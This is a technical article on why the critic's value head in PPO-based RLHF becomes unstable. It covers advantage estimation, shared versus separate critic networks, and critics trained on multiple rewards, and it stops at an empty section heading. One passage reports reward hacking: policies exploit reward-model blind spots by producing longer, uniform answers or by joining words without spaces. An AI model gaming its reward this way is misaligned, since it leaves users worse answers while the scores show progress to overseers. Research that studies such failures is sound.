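# Instability of the Value Head in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

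## What the value head does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from those comparisons to score answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Most early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that needs another network, the critic. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each token the critic predicts how much reward the rest of the answer will bring. The value head is the critic's last layer, which turns the vector that the layers below produce for each token into a single number, the prediction.

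PPO uses the value head's reward prediction at every update. Tokens that led to more reward than predicted become more likely, and tokens that led to less become less likely. A wrong prediction can therefore change a token's probability in the wrong direction. Wrong predictions are hard to avoid because the value head has to predict the results of a language model that changes with each update.

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The recipe's three stages are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model on human comparisons, and PPO against that reward model. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

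The critic enters only at the third stage, but it inherits a peculiarity from the second. The reward model $r$ learns by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer that the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one that the annotator rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: add the same constant to every score and nothing changes. The zero point of the reward is thus a matter of convention. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, shift the scores so that human-written reference answers average zero. The critic has to predict the actual number, constant included, so a later shift in the reward scale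 would turn a good critic into a bad one overnight.

### One training step

PPO usually keeps four networks in memory. The policy, or actor, is the language model being trained, which chooses the next token. The reference model is a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, and both it and the reward model stay frozen. The critic is typically another large language model, with the value head in place of the layer that chooses words, although in some implementations the policy and critic share one body, with a head for each, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives the need to coordinate four models as a reason the method is hard to scale. Even for a policy of 6.9 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models out of GPU memory during training.

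Each training step begins with the policy writing answers to a batch of prompts. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, sampled 512 answers at a time, each of at most 53 tokens. The reward model then gives each finished answer one score, which the training program places on the last token. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, an answer that never reaches its end marker gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model was trained to score answers only at that marker.

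Next the program subtracts a penalty at every token for drifting away from the reference model. The reward at token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens becomes

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(x, y).$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the token $y_t$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.05 in the summarisation work). The symbol $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer and keeps the answers close to those that the reward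 model saw in training. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the same arrangement, in which every token but the last carries only the KL term, so the reward model's score arrives only at the end.

The critic now processes the same answers and outputs a value at each token. The program uses the values and rewards to compute each token's advantage, which measures how much better the token turned out than the critic predicted. It then updates the policy with the advantages and the critic with the observed rewards. Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch before they discard it and sample again. Their full run of a million answers takes about 2,000 such rounds, and in each one the critic evaluates answers from a slightly different policy.

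### Return, value and advantage

The return is the reward that the policy collects from a given token to the end of the answer:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and can make later rewards count for less. Researchers working on language models almost always set it to 1. The score applies to the whole answer, so there is no good reason to shrink it for the early tokens.

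The value function is the average return from a partial answer onwards, if the current policy writes the rest:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t\,\right].$$

The critic estimates this function from only one sampled return per answer, and the same partial answer may end well in one sample and badly in another.

The advantage of a token is the difference between the average return after writing it and the average return before the policy made its choice:

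$$A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = \underbrace{r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})}_{\text{after the token}} \;-\; \underbrace{V^{\pi}(s_t)}_{\text{before it}}.$$

In reinforcement learning, $a_t$ is an action, which here is the next token. A positive advantage means the token is better than the policy's usual choice at that point.

Why involve a critic at all? One could push every token in proportion to the return of its answer, and on average the push would go in the right direction. The trouble is noise, since the return of a long answer reflects hundreds of choices besides the one in question. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a compromise, now standard in PPO under the name GAE. It starts from the one-step surprise, or temporal-difference residual,

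$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which compares the critic's prediction at one token with the reward just received plus its prediction at the next. GAE adds up the surprises from the current token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Implementations compute the advantage estimates backwards from the end of the answer. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, write the recursion as $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$.

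The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimate depends on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step temporal-difference error remains, which uses the critic's next prediction in place of all later rewards. Lowering $\lambda$ between these extremes reduces noise but increases dependence on the critic. Huang and colleagues use 0.95.

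The 2015 paper's most important result for the stability of the value head is that, with $\gamma$ at 1, setting $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias, or systematic error, only when the critic is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues regarded this bias as worse than noise, because more samples do not remove it and it can stop training from converging to a good solution, or from converging at all. Their experiments taught simulated robots to walk, using networks with somewhat more than ten thousand parameters. The critics in RLHF are a hundred thousand times larger or more, and their reward arrives all at once at the end of the response. The mathematics still applies, but the robot experiments are weak evidence of how accurate such a critic will be.

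### The two losses

PPO turns the advantages into a policy update through a clipped loss, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

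The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. It starts at 1 and changes over repeated passes through the batch. If the advantage is positive, minimizing the loss pushes the token's probability up until the ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$, beyond which the token's gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the push is downward and the gradient is zero below $1-\epsilon$. A common setting for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

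Clipping greatly improved performance in the original PPO experiments. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the unclipped version averaged −0.39 and the version with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. But the clip only limits how far a token's probability moves in the direction set by the advantage. If a critic error flips the sign of the advantage, PPO still moves the probability in the wrong direction, though by a limited amount.

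The critic learns by regression. Its target is usually the advantage plus the value at sampling time, $\hat{R}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, which at $\lambda = 1$ equals the observed return. The simplest loss is the squared error $(V_{\phi}(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2$, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights. Many implementations also clip the new prediction so that it stays near the old one, and keep the larger of the two errors:

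$$L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\max\Big(\big(V_{\phi} - \hat{R}_t\big)^2,\; \big(\operatorname{clip}(V_{\phi},\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon_v,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon_v) - \hat{R}_t\big)^2\Big)\right].$$

Suppose the old prediction was 0.2, the target is 0.93 and $\epsilon_v$ is 0.2. The critic gets the full gradient until its prediction passes 0.4. After that, the clipped error is the larger of the two and no longer depends on the weights, so the token contributes no gradient until the next batch. A prediction that moves away from the target still gets the full gradient back toward it. The limit is in units of reward, so 0.2 is loose when rewards run from 0 to 1 and tight when a single answer can score 4.5, as one does in the logs that Huang and colleagues published with the same setting.

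When the policy and critic share layers, training uses a weighted sum of their losses, which requires choosing a coefficient for the value loss (0.1 in the summarisation work). When the networks are fully separate, each loss trains only its own network.

### Value function and reward model

A critic and a reward model estimate different quantities, although both are language models that output a single number and many teams initialize the critic from the reward model's weights.

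The reward model is trained to score finished answers, so its outputs at earlier tokens have no defined meaning. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the output is −4.87 at the first token, varies between about −4 and −7 for much of the answer, and reaches 0.65 at the end marker, which is the only one of these values that is a score. A critic has to produce a usable number at every token, and Zheng and colleagues cite this difference when they call the reward model a less than perfect starting point for a critic.

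The reward model also gives a fixed answer the same score however the policy changes, whereas the value of a partial answer depends on the policy that will complete it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) defines the critic's output as the expected value of an incomplete response under the active policy, and most of the difficulty comes from this dependence on the active policy. For example, the first half of a proof has a low value if the current policy usually gets the second half wrong. Once the policy has learned to finish such proofs, the same text has a much higher value. The return in RLHF also includes future KL penalties, so the value of a partial answer also changes as the policy departs from the reference model and those penalties change.

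None of this requires a learned reward model. In much recent work the reward is verifiable, meaning a program checks whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), whose experiments mostly use such tasks, defines the value function in the same way, as the expected return of what the policy will write after a given prefix. The source of the reward affects how noisy and exploitable the reward is, but does not change the critic's task.

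### A four-token example

In a simple example, a four-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end. There is no KL penalty, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.95. The critic predicts 0.2 from the prompt alone, then 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 after the first, second and third tokens. The predictions rise because the answer looks better with each token.

The calculation runs backwards from the last token, whose advantage is 1 − 0.7 = 0.30. The third token's advantage is its one-step prediction error, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, plus 95% of the last token's 0.30, which rounds to 0.49. The table gives the rest and a second case in which the critic wrongly predicts 1.0 after the first token.

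| Token | Value before the token | Advantage | Value with one error | Advantage with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

With sensible predictions, all four tokens become more likely, as they should in a successful answer. With the error, the second token becomes slightly less likely, even though the token and the reward are the same. This happens because the critic had already predicted the maximum reward, so the answer could only fall short of that prediction.

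The critic's error affects both tokens, and the smaller effect, on the first token, is harder to remove. The error lowers the advantage of the second token by 0.6, whichever token the policy writes there. Given enough samples from the same prefix, these shifts cancel out, and Schulman and colleagues showed in 2015 that the term $-V(s_t)$ adds no bias. A real run seldom visits the same prefix often enough for the shifts to cancel within a batch, so they add noise to the policy update. The first token gains 0.03 because it leads to a state that the critic overrates. Every answer that opens with this token receives the same bonus, so more sampling does not remove it. The bonus equals the critic's error times $1-\lambda$, so it would be zero at $\lambda = 1$ and the full 0.6 at $\lambda = 0$.

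This error is hard to detect from the critic's own loss. The target for the second prediction is 0.96 in both cases. The faulty prediction of 1.0 misses it by 0.04 and the sensible prediction of 0.4 misses it by 0.56, so the faulty critic has the lower loss at that token. The error raises the loss only on answers that start the same way and fail. If 0.4 is exactly right, four in ten answers with this start earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Against those returns, the correct prediction has an average squared error of 0.24 and the faulty one has 0.60. Even a perfect critic therefore has a value loss well above zero, at a level that depends on how uncertain the tasks are.

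### From critic error to policy and back

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed policy, but during training the policy and the critic affect each other. Errors in the critic distort the advantages used to update the policy. The updated policy writes different continuations, which changes the true values, so the critic, which learned from the earlier policy's answers, becomes wrong in new places. In the example, if a few updates raise the success rate after the first token from 0.4 to 0.8, a critic that was exactly right is now off by 0.4 even though its weights have not changed.

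This loop runs in every actor-critic method and is usually harmless. Each batch brings new returns that correct the critic, and the clipped loss limits how far the policy moves in one step. The loop causes problems when the policy changes faster than the critic can adapt, or when the critic starts out so inaccurate that the early updates carry little information. Venkatraman and colleagues observe that the critic generally improves with training but can temporarily lag behind a changing policy. They also suspect that relying on a poorly fitted critic early on has compounding effects that slow all later learning.

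They suspect this because of an odd result in their Sudoku runs, where a program checks the moves. Training with an ordinary critic did worse there than training with a group baseline, which replaces the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Yet when they blended the two and set the proportions from the data, the critic got a larger share on Sudoku than on any other task. Apparently the critic became useful, but too late for the run that had depended on it from the start. They did not test this hypothesis separately. If it is right, noise alone is enough to set a run back, because these experiments used $\lambda = 1$, where a bad critic adds noise to the policy update but no bias.

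Instability of the value head covers several related failures. The value loss may diverge, with prediction errors growing from update to update. The critic may produce gradients large enough to destabilize its own weights, and the policy's too where the two share layers. The advantages may be persistently biased, possibly without any sign of trouble in the loss curves. The policy may also get worse as a result of any of these problems.

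A policy can also deteriorate when the critic is accurate. When Zheng and colleagues trained against a learned reward model, the reward rose and the training losses settled smoothly, but human and GPT-4 evaluations showed no matching improvement. The policy had found patterns that the reward model overrated, and its answers had grown longer and more uniform. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached higher reward than the others by joining words without spaces, but the GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time. In both cases the optimisation increased the reward as intended, and a more accurate critic might only have produced the same result sooner.

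## Sharing the language model's layers or giving the critic its own

The value head needs a transformer beneath it to process the partial answer. It can share the policy's backbone (the transformer layers beneath an output head), which already processes the same tokens, or the critic can have its own network. Several arrangements lie in between. Sharing saves memory and lets the critic use what the policy has learned about language. But the value loss then changes the policy's weights directly, whereas a separate critic's errors affect the policy only through the advantages.

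### How the value loss changes the policy

With a fully shared backbone, one optimizer minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\,L_{\text{value}},$$

where the coefficient $c$ sets the weight of the value loss. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state, the vector that the backbone produces for the partial answer $s_t$, and let the value head be linear, so that $V(s_t) = w^{\top} h_t + b$. For the squared-error loss $\tfrac12 (V(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2$, the chain rule gives

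$$\frac{\partial\,(c L_{\text{value}})}{\partial h_t} = c\,\big(V(s_t) - \hat{R}_t\big)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial\,(c L_{\text{value}})}{\partial \theta} = c\,\big(V(s_t) - \hat{R}_t\big)\,J_t^{\top} w.$$

$\theta$ is the backbone's weights, and $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial \theta$ is how the hidden state changes with them. The gradient that reaches the backbone at $h_t$ is the coefficient times the prediction error times the head's weights.

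The value head's prediction error depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. A new value head predicts values near zero. If the reward model's scores average 5, the head is wrong by about 5 at every token, and the gradient it sends into the backbone is ten times as large as it would be with an error of 0.5. The errors also share a sign, so the gradients from thousands of tokens add up instead of cancelling. A value-loss coefficient of 0.1 only reduces the gradient to what an error of 0.5 would produce with a coefficient of 1.

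Centring the scores, as Huang and colleagues do, removes their offset but does not change their spread. If the scores vary ten times as widely, the value head's errors grow about tenfold. Its weights must also grow about tenfold to produce these larger predictions from the same hidden states, so the gradient entering the backbone becomes about a hundred times as large. Many implementations rescale each batch of advantages to unit variance, so the policy's gradient does not grow with the scores.

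The policy loss has its own gradient at the hidden state. Until clipping takes effect, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{policy}}}{\partial h_t} = -\rho_t \hat{A}_t\, U^{\top}\big(e_{y_t} - \pi_t\big),$$

where $U$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, $\pi_t$ is the vector of the policy's probabilities, and $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. The bracket is close to zero when the policy was already almost certain of the token, as it is for much of ordinary text. The value gradient has no such factor. Suppose the advantage and the ratio $\rho_t$ are both 1, all weight vectors have length 1, and the policy gave the chosen token a probability of 0.99. The policy gradient then has length 0.02 at most. With $c = 0.1$, the value gradient has length 0.5 at an error of 5, and still 0.05 at an error of 0.5. On such tokens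 the critic has more influence on the backbone than the policy does, although the pushes from a reasonably accurate critic vary in sign and partly cancel over a batch.

PPO's clipping stops only the policy gradient, so in a shared backbone the value gradient can still push a token's probability past the clipping limit. Adam, the usual optimizer, does little to prevent this. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a large value gradient barely changes the size of the step but accounts for most of it.

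The two gradients can also conflict in direction. If $g_\pi$ and $g_V$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights, a small plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the policy loss by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_\pi \rVert^2 + c\; g_\pi \cdot g_V\big).$$

When the second term is negative and larger than the first, the step makes the policy worse by its own measure.

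The policy can also interfere with the critic. *DNA* (2022) found that the policy gradient is much noisier than the gradient for value learning and needs larger batches. It illustrates the danger with a toy problem in which one network learns a sine and a cosine function through two output heads, while the noise on one function's training data varies from slight to overwhelming. That noise affects the features both heads share. Adjusting the coefficient $c$ cannot prevent interference in both directions at once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a dominant critic loss makes the shared features good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy, while a dominant policy loss leaves the critic inaccurate, which can destabilise training.

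### From one network to two

Full sharing adds very few parameters and little computation. For a 7-billion-parameter model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, a linear value head adds 4,097 weights, and one pass through the backbone serves both heads. But full sharing does not prevent any of the interference described above. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark for language models in multi-turn tasks, used this arrangement, and in some runs, mostly in a maze, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Its developers could not explain why. The collapses are consistent with interference, but the shared backbone is only one of several possible causes.

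Freezing part of the backbone limits the damage from value errors. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter policy with the lower 64 of its 80 layers frozen and the upper 16 shared between policy and critic. The value head was a small network with two hidden layers, and a method called PopArt adjusted for changes in the scale of the values. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) applied the same split to a 70-billion-parameter model. Both teams chose this setup to save memory, but it also meant that value errors could alter only the top 16 layers of the backbone.

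Blocking the gradient of the value loss protects the whole backbone. The value head still takes the hidden state as input, but the loss does not propagate any further down (programmers call this detaching). Memory use stays close to that of full sharing. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system that works from sound and depth images, uses a detached head because interference is a particular risk while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the returns. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a somewhat larger critic that combines a language model's hidden states through an attention layer, also without sending gradients back. Reusing hidden states that are already computed avoids extra passes through the model.

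A detached critic can use only the features that the policy has. If the hidden state does not record whether an argument went wrong three paragraphs earlier, training the value head cannot add that information. The features also shift with every policy update, so the head must keep adapting to new inputs as well as new returns.

One remedy is for the language model and the critic to share the lower layers and have separate upper layers. If the lower layers stay frozen, this removes gradient interference, because no trainable weight receives gradients from both losses. In the 80-layer models described above, giving the critic its own copy of the 16 trainable layers would increase the number of layers in memory from 80 to 96. If the lower layers are also trained, both losses still update them, and the separate upper layers only let each network learn some features of its own.

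#### Adapters on a common base

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to every layer. Its method, Hydra-PPO, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and instead trains small added matrices called adapters. Hydra-PPO first fine-tunes one model with two heads, one that generates text and one that scores answers. For PPO, it freezes this model and adds one set of adapters for the policy and another for the critic. The model acts as the policy or the critic depending on which set is on, and with both sets off it serves as the reference model and the reward model.

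The comparison below is for Llama 7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. LoRA-PPO keeps four copies of the base model. Joined Hydra-PPO uses a single set of adapters for both policy and critic. The memory and time figures come from training on StackExchange questions and answers. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of the others, and the win rates are averages over four datasets.

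| Method | Base models | Adapter sets | Batch size | Memory for models (GB) | Total memory (GB) | Seconds per sample | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-PPO | 4 | 2 | 1 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 18.75 | 50.7% |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14.3 | 67.9 | 5.01 | 46.5% |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 2 | 4 | 15.9 | 71.1 | 6.47 | 55.5% |

Santacroce and colleagues used the memory they saved for larger batches, so total memory hardly changes but the time per sample falls by 65%. They estimate that ordinary PPO, which trains every weight, would need about 220 GB even for a batch of one. Keeping the critic's adapters separate takes 1.6 GB more memory and about a second and a half longer per sample than the joined version, because the policy and the critic need separate passes through the base model.

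#### Alternating phases

A different approach separates the two losses in time. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, wanted the policy to benefit from features that value training produces without suffering interference during policy updates. Their algorithm has two networks, and the policy network carries an extra value head that exists only to shape its features. In the policy phase, PPO trains the policy and the critic separately. After 32 rounds comes an auxiliary phase, in which the policy network minimises

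$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2\big] + \beta_{\text{clone}}\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\theta}\big)\big].$$

The first term trains the extra value head, $V_{\theta_\pi}$, and through it the policy's layers. The second penalises any change in the policy's action distribution, so that value training can change the features in those layers while the policy behaves as before. Ordinary PPO with a shared network has no such term, so value gradients can also change the policy's behaviour.

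The phasic algorithm learned faster than PPO in nearly every game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, even though Cobbe and colleagues had tuned PPO's value coefficient. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, which they took as a sign that value updates disturb the policy even with these safeguards.

They also measured how many passes each network should make over a batch. One pass was nearly always enough for the policy, but value training kept benefiting up to about six. Ordinary PPO did best with three, apparently a compromise between the two. Any RLHF team that uses a shared network and makes several passes over each batch has to make the same compromise, because every pass trains both heads.

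The method's main drawback is that it needs a second network, which doubles the number of parameters. Cobbe and colleagues found that a single network did almost as well if they detached the value head during the policy phase, so that its gradient didn't reach the shared layers, and let the gradient through during the auxiliary phase. They had worried that a detached head would predict badly, and suspected that the full gradient in the auxiliary phase prevented this. If the head is permanently detached, the value gradient never reaches the shared layers.

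#### A separate network

If the critic is a separate network, the value loss cannot alter the policy's features. The critic can also have its own learning rate and number of passes over the data. However, the second network takes up memory and can be as large as the policy. *T1* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, pairs a 122-billion-parameter policy with a critic of the same size and runs them alternately on the same processors.

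### How strong is the evidence for separation?

The most direct evidence from RLHF comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI summarisation work that Huang and colleagues reproduced. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave the critic entirely separate parameters to keep value updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy" early in training, when a new value head makes its largest errors. In an appendix comparison, the separate network reaches clearly higher reward than the shared network of an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

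The appendix measures success by the reward model's score, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better summaries. Using separate networks also made it possible to start the critic from the reward model's weights, so part of the gain may have come from this better starting point rather than from avoiding interference.

The Hydra-PPO experiments avoid the second problem because the joined and separate versions start from the same two-headed model. With separate adapters, PPO raised Llama 7b's average win rate from 48.5% to 55.5%. With joined adapters, PPO lowered it to 46.5%. The gap was widest on summarisation, where the separate version reached 61.6% and the joined version 43.1%, but the joined version was a point ahead on one group of chat datasets. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that joining the policy and the critic amplified PPO's instability. But the joined version also has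 half as many trainable weights, so lack of capacity could explain some of the drop.

A smaller model, OPT-1.3b, again did better with separate adapters than with joined ones (52.3% against 47.5%), but LoRA-PPO, with its four base models, reached 56.6%. Most of LoRA-PPO's lead was there before PPO began. The two-headed starting model had a win rate of 43.5%, against 49.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned model, and PPO then improved both by similar amounts. Sharing a frozen base between policy and critic probably did little harm during PPO, and the harm came earlier, when a small model had to learn both to write answers and to score them with the same weights.

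Studies of other tasks are much larger but use far smaller networks. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to control simulated robots. They drew the related settings at random and compared the 95th percentile of the results, roughly what a team would get by trying 20 configurations and keeping the best. This is fairer than changing one setting and leaving the rest at values tuned for the alternative. Separate networks appeared better on four of five robots. On one robot, the best critic had 256 units per layer and the best policy only 16 to 32, a difference that full sharing does not allow. But these networks start from random weights, so there is no pretrained policy to damage, and their inputs are simple enough that sharing features helps little.

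Procgen ought to be a better test of shared features because its input is an image, but published results on it conflict. Cobbe and colleagues found sharing critical for ordinary PPO. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) found that separation improved PPO's scores on both the training levels and new ones. The separated model also beat a shared one with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the gain. Since the two studies reached opposite results with the same algorithm and benchmark, network design and tuning probably matter as much as sharing does.

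Garcin and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble from sharing layers that is unrelated to gradient size. In one of their examples, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The policy can act well using only whether the current part is defective, but the critic can't predict the return without the number of parts still to come. The most compact features for one task are useless for the other, and a shared network of limited size may be unable to represent both.

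Their measurements on Procgen fit this account. After separation, the critic's features contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features had, and the policy's contained 20% less. The reduction helps the policy, because features that identify a training level encourage memorising it. Each hidden state in a language model has thousands of entries, which leaves much more room for both kinds of feature, so the limit may matter less in RLHF.

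Giving the critic its own network stops the value loss's gradients from reaching the policy, but the critic still influences the policy indirectly. The separated policy's features held 37% more information about value than the shared ones did, although they were never trained on a value loss. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the data. The critic affects the advantages, which steer the policy towards situations that are informative about value, and the policy's features then reflect those situations. Some changes to the critic's training improved its predictions but made the policy worse.

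The RLHF evidence as a whole favours giving the policy and the critic separate trainable weights. It does not show that they need two complete networks, since Hydra-PPO with one frozen base model matched or beat a setup with four base models at 7 billion parameters.

### The case for shared features

The usual reason for sharing layers is to save memory, but some recent work argues that the policy's features are also a good basis for predicting reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that information about value can be recovered from a policy's internal states across several domains and model sizes, and uses those states instead of a separate critic to estimate a baseline. This is plausible, since a model's internal states halfway through a proof may well contain some information about how the proof is going.

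Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026) suggest in *Let Credit Follow Computation* that language model training may have moved away from critics because conventional critics are poorly matched to the values they must predict over long answers, and that nothing in language models rules critics out. Their critic takes hidden states from several upper layers of the policy and uses the policy's attention weights to pick out relevant earlier tokens. It adds less than 0.5% to the number of parameters. They also replace the fixed discount factor with a gate, a number between 0.1 and 0.9 that depends on how concentrated the policy's attention is at each token.

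The new critic and the variable gate were tested separately and together on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, with five runs of a 4-billion-parameter model for each combination. The new critic raised final accuracy from 52.6% to 56.4% with a fixed gate, and from 55.2% to 61.4% with the variable gate. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that the critic accounts for, rose from −0.15 to 0.45 with the fixed gate and from −0.08 to 0.52 with the variable gate. A negative value means that the critic did worse than a constant prediction.

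These results give limited support for sharing. All four combinations use the policy's features, so the experiment compares a simple critic with a more elaborate one on the same backbone and never tests a separate network. The paper also does not specify whether the value loss updates that backbone, and interference can occur only if it does. The critic's targets are also unusual for RLHF. With the fixed gate of 0.61, a reward ten tokens ahead counts for less than 1% of its size, whereas a critic in RLHF normally has to predict the undiscounted reward of a whole answer. The experiment does show that a poor critic on a shared backbone may need a better way of extracting information from it, so a team should not assume that interference is the cause.

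Both designs may be limited by the critic's depth. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) points out that an ordinary critic must estimate the value in one pass through a fixed number of layers, while the value itself can depend on a long computation. For a family of specially constructed tasks, computing the value is P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Such problems are widely believed to be unsolvable with the shallow parallel computation that a single pass allows. This result concerns worst cases and does not show that everyday prompts reach the limit. If some do, a separate critic of the same kind would fail for the same reason as a shared one. The paper proposes a more expressive, generative critic instead.

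### Several rewards on one critic

Interference can also arise within the critic when training uses more than one reward, such as a helpfulness score and a check for correct answers. If a single value head tries to predict each of $M$ returns $G_1, \dots, G_M$ with the same number $v$, its squared error splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} (v - G_m)^2 = M\,(v - \bar{G})^2 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} (G_m - \bar{G})^2,$$

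where $\bar{G}$ is the average return. No choice of $v$ reduces the second part. If one return is 4 and the other 0, the best single prediction is 2, which is wrong by 2 for both.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tested a separate value head for each reward on one critic backbone. Their policy was an image generator, and its three rewards measured how well an image matched its description, how much people would like it, and whether it contained the requested objects. Separate heads did better on all three. The score for requested objects rose from 0.424 to 0.499, and the other two rose less. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards having different scales and depending on different visual content, which separate heads can accommodate. The argument about scale also applies to RLHF on text, although image generation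 is a very different task.

*Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models* proposes the same architecture for language models. It proves that the loss with several heads has a lower irreducible error than the loss with one, and reports better critics and policies in PPO training on web search and mathematics. Using a whole critic for each reward would multiply the memory required. Separate heads are also useful when the prediction targets differ in other ways. *VETTA* (2026), which trains agents over many turns, uses one head to value each turn as a whole and another to value each token within it.

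A single head that predicts the weighted sum of the rewards avoids the problem in the equation, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expected rewards. Separate heads still let a team see which reward the critic predicts badly and change the weights between rewards without making the critic's existing predictions obsolete.

Separate heads do not remove the scale problem. All the heads send gradients into the critic's backbone, and the reward with the largest errors will dominate there unless the team rescales it, much as an uncentred value loss dominates a backbone shared with the policy. Separate heads also cannot reconcile rewards that conflict in the policy. Lu and Jiang (2026) found that when a language model trains on a combination of several objectives, some often improve while others get worse. To a first approximation, an objective improves if its reward correlates positively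 with the combined score across the sampled answers, and gets worse if the correlation is negative. This would be true even if the critic predicted every reward perfectly.

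## Choosing the critic's starting weights and pretraining it

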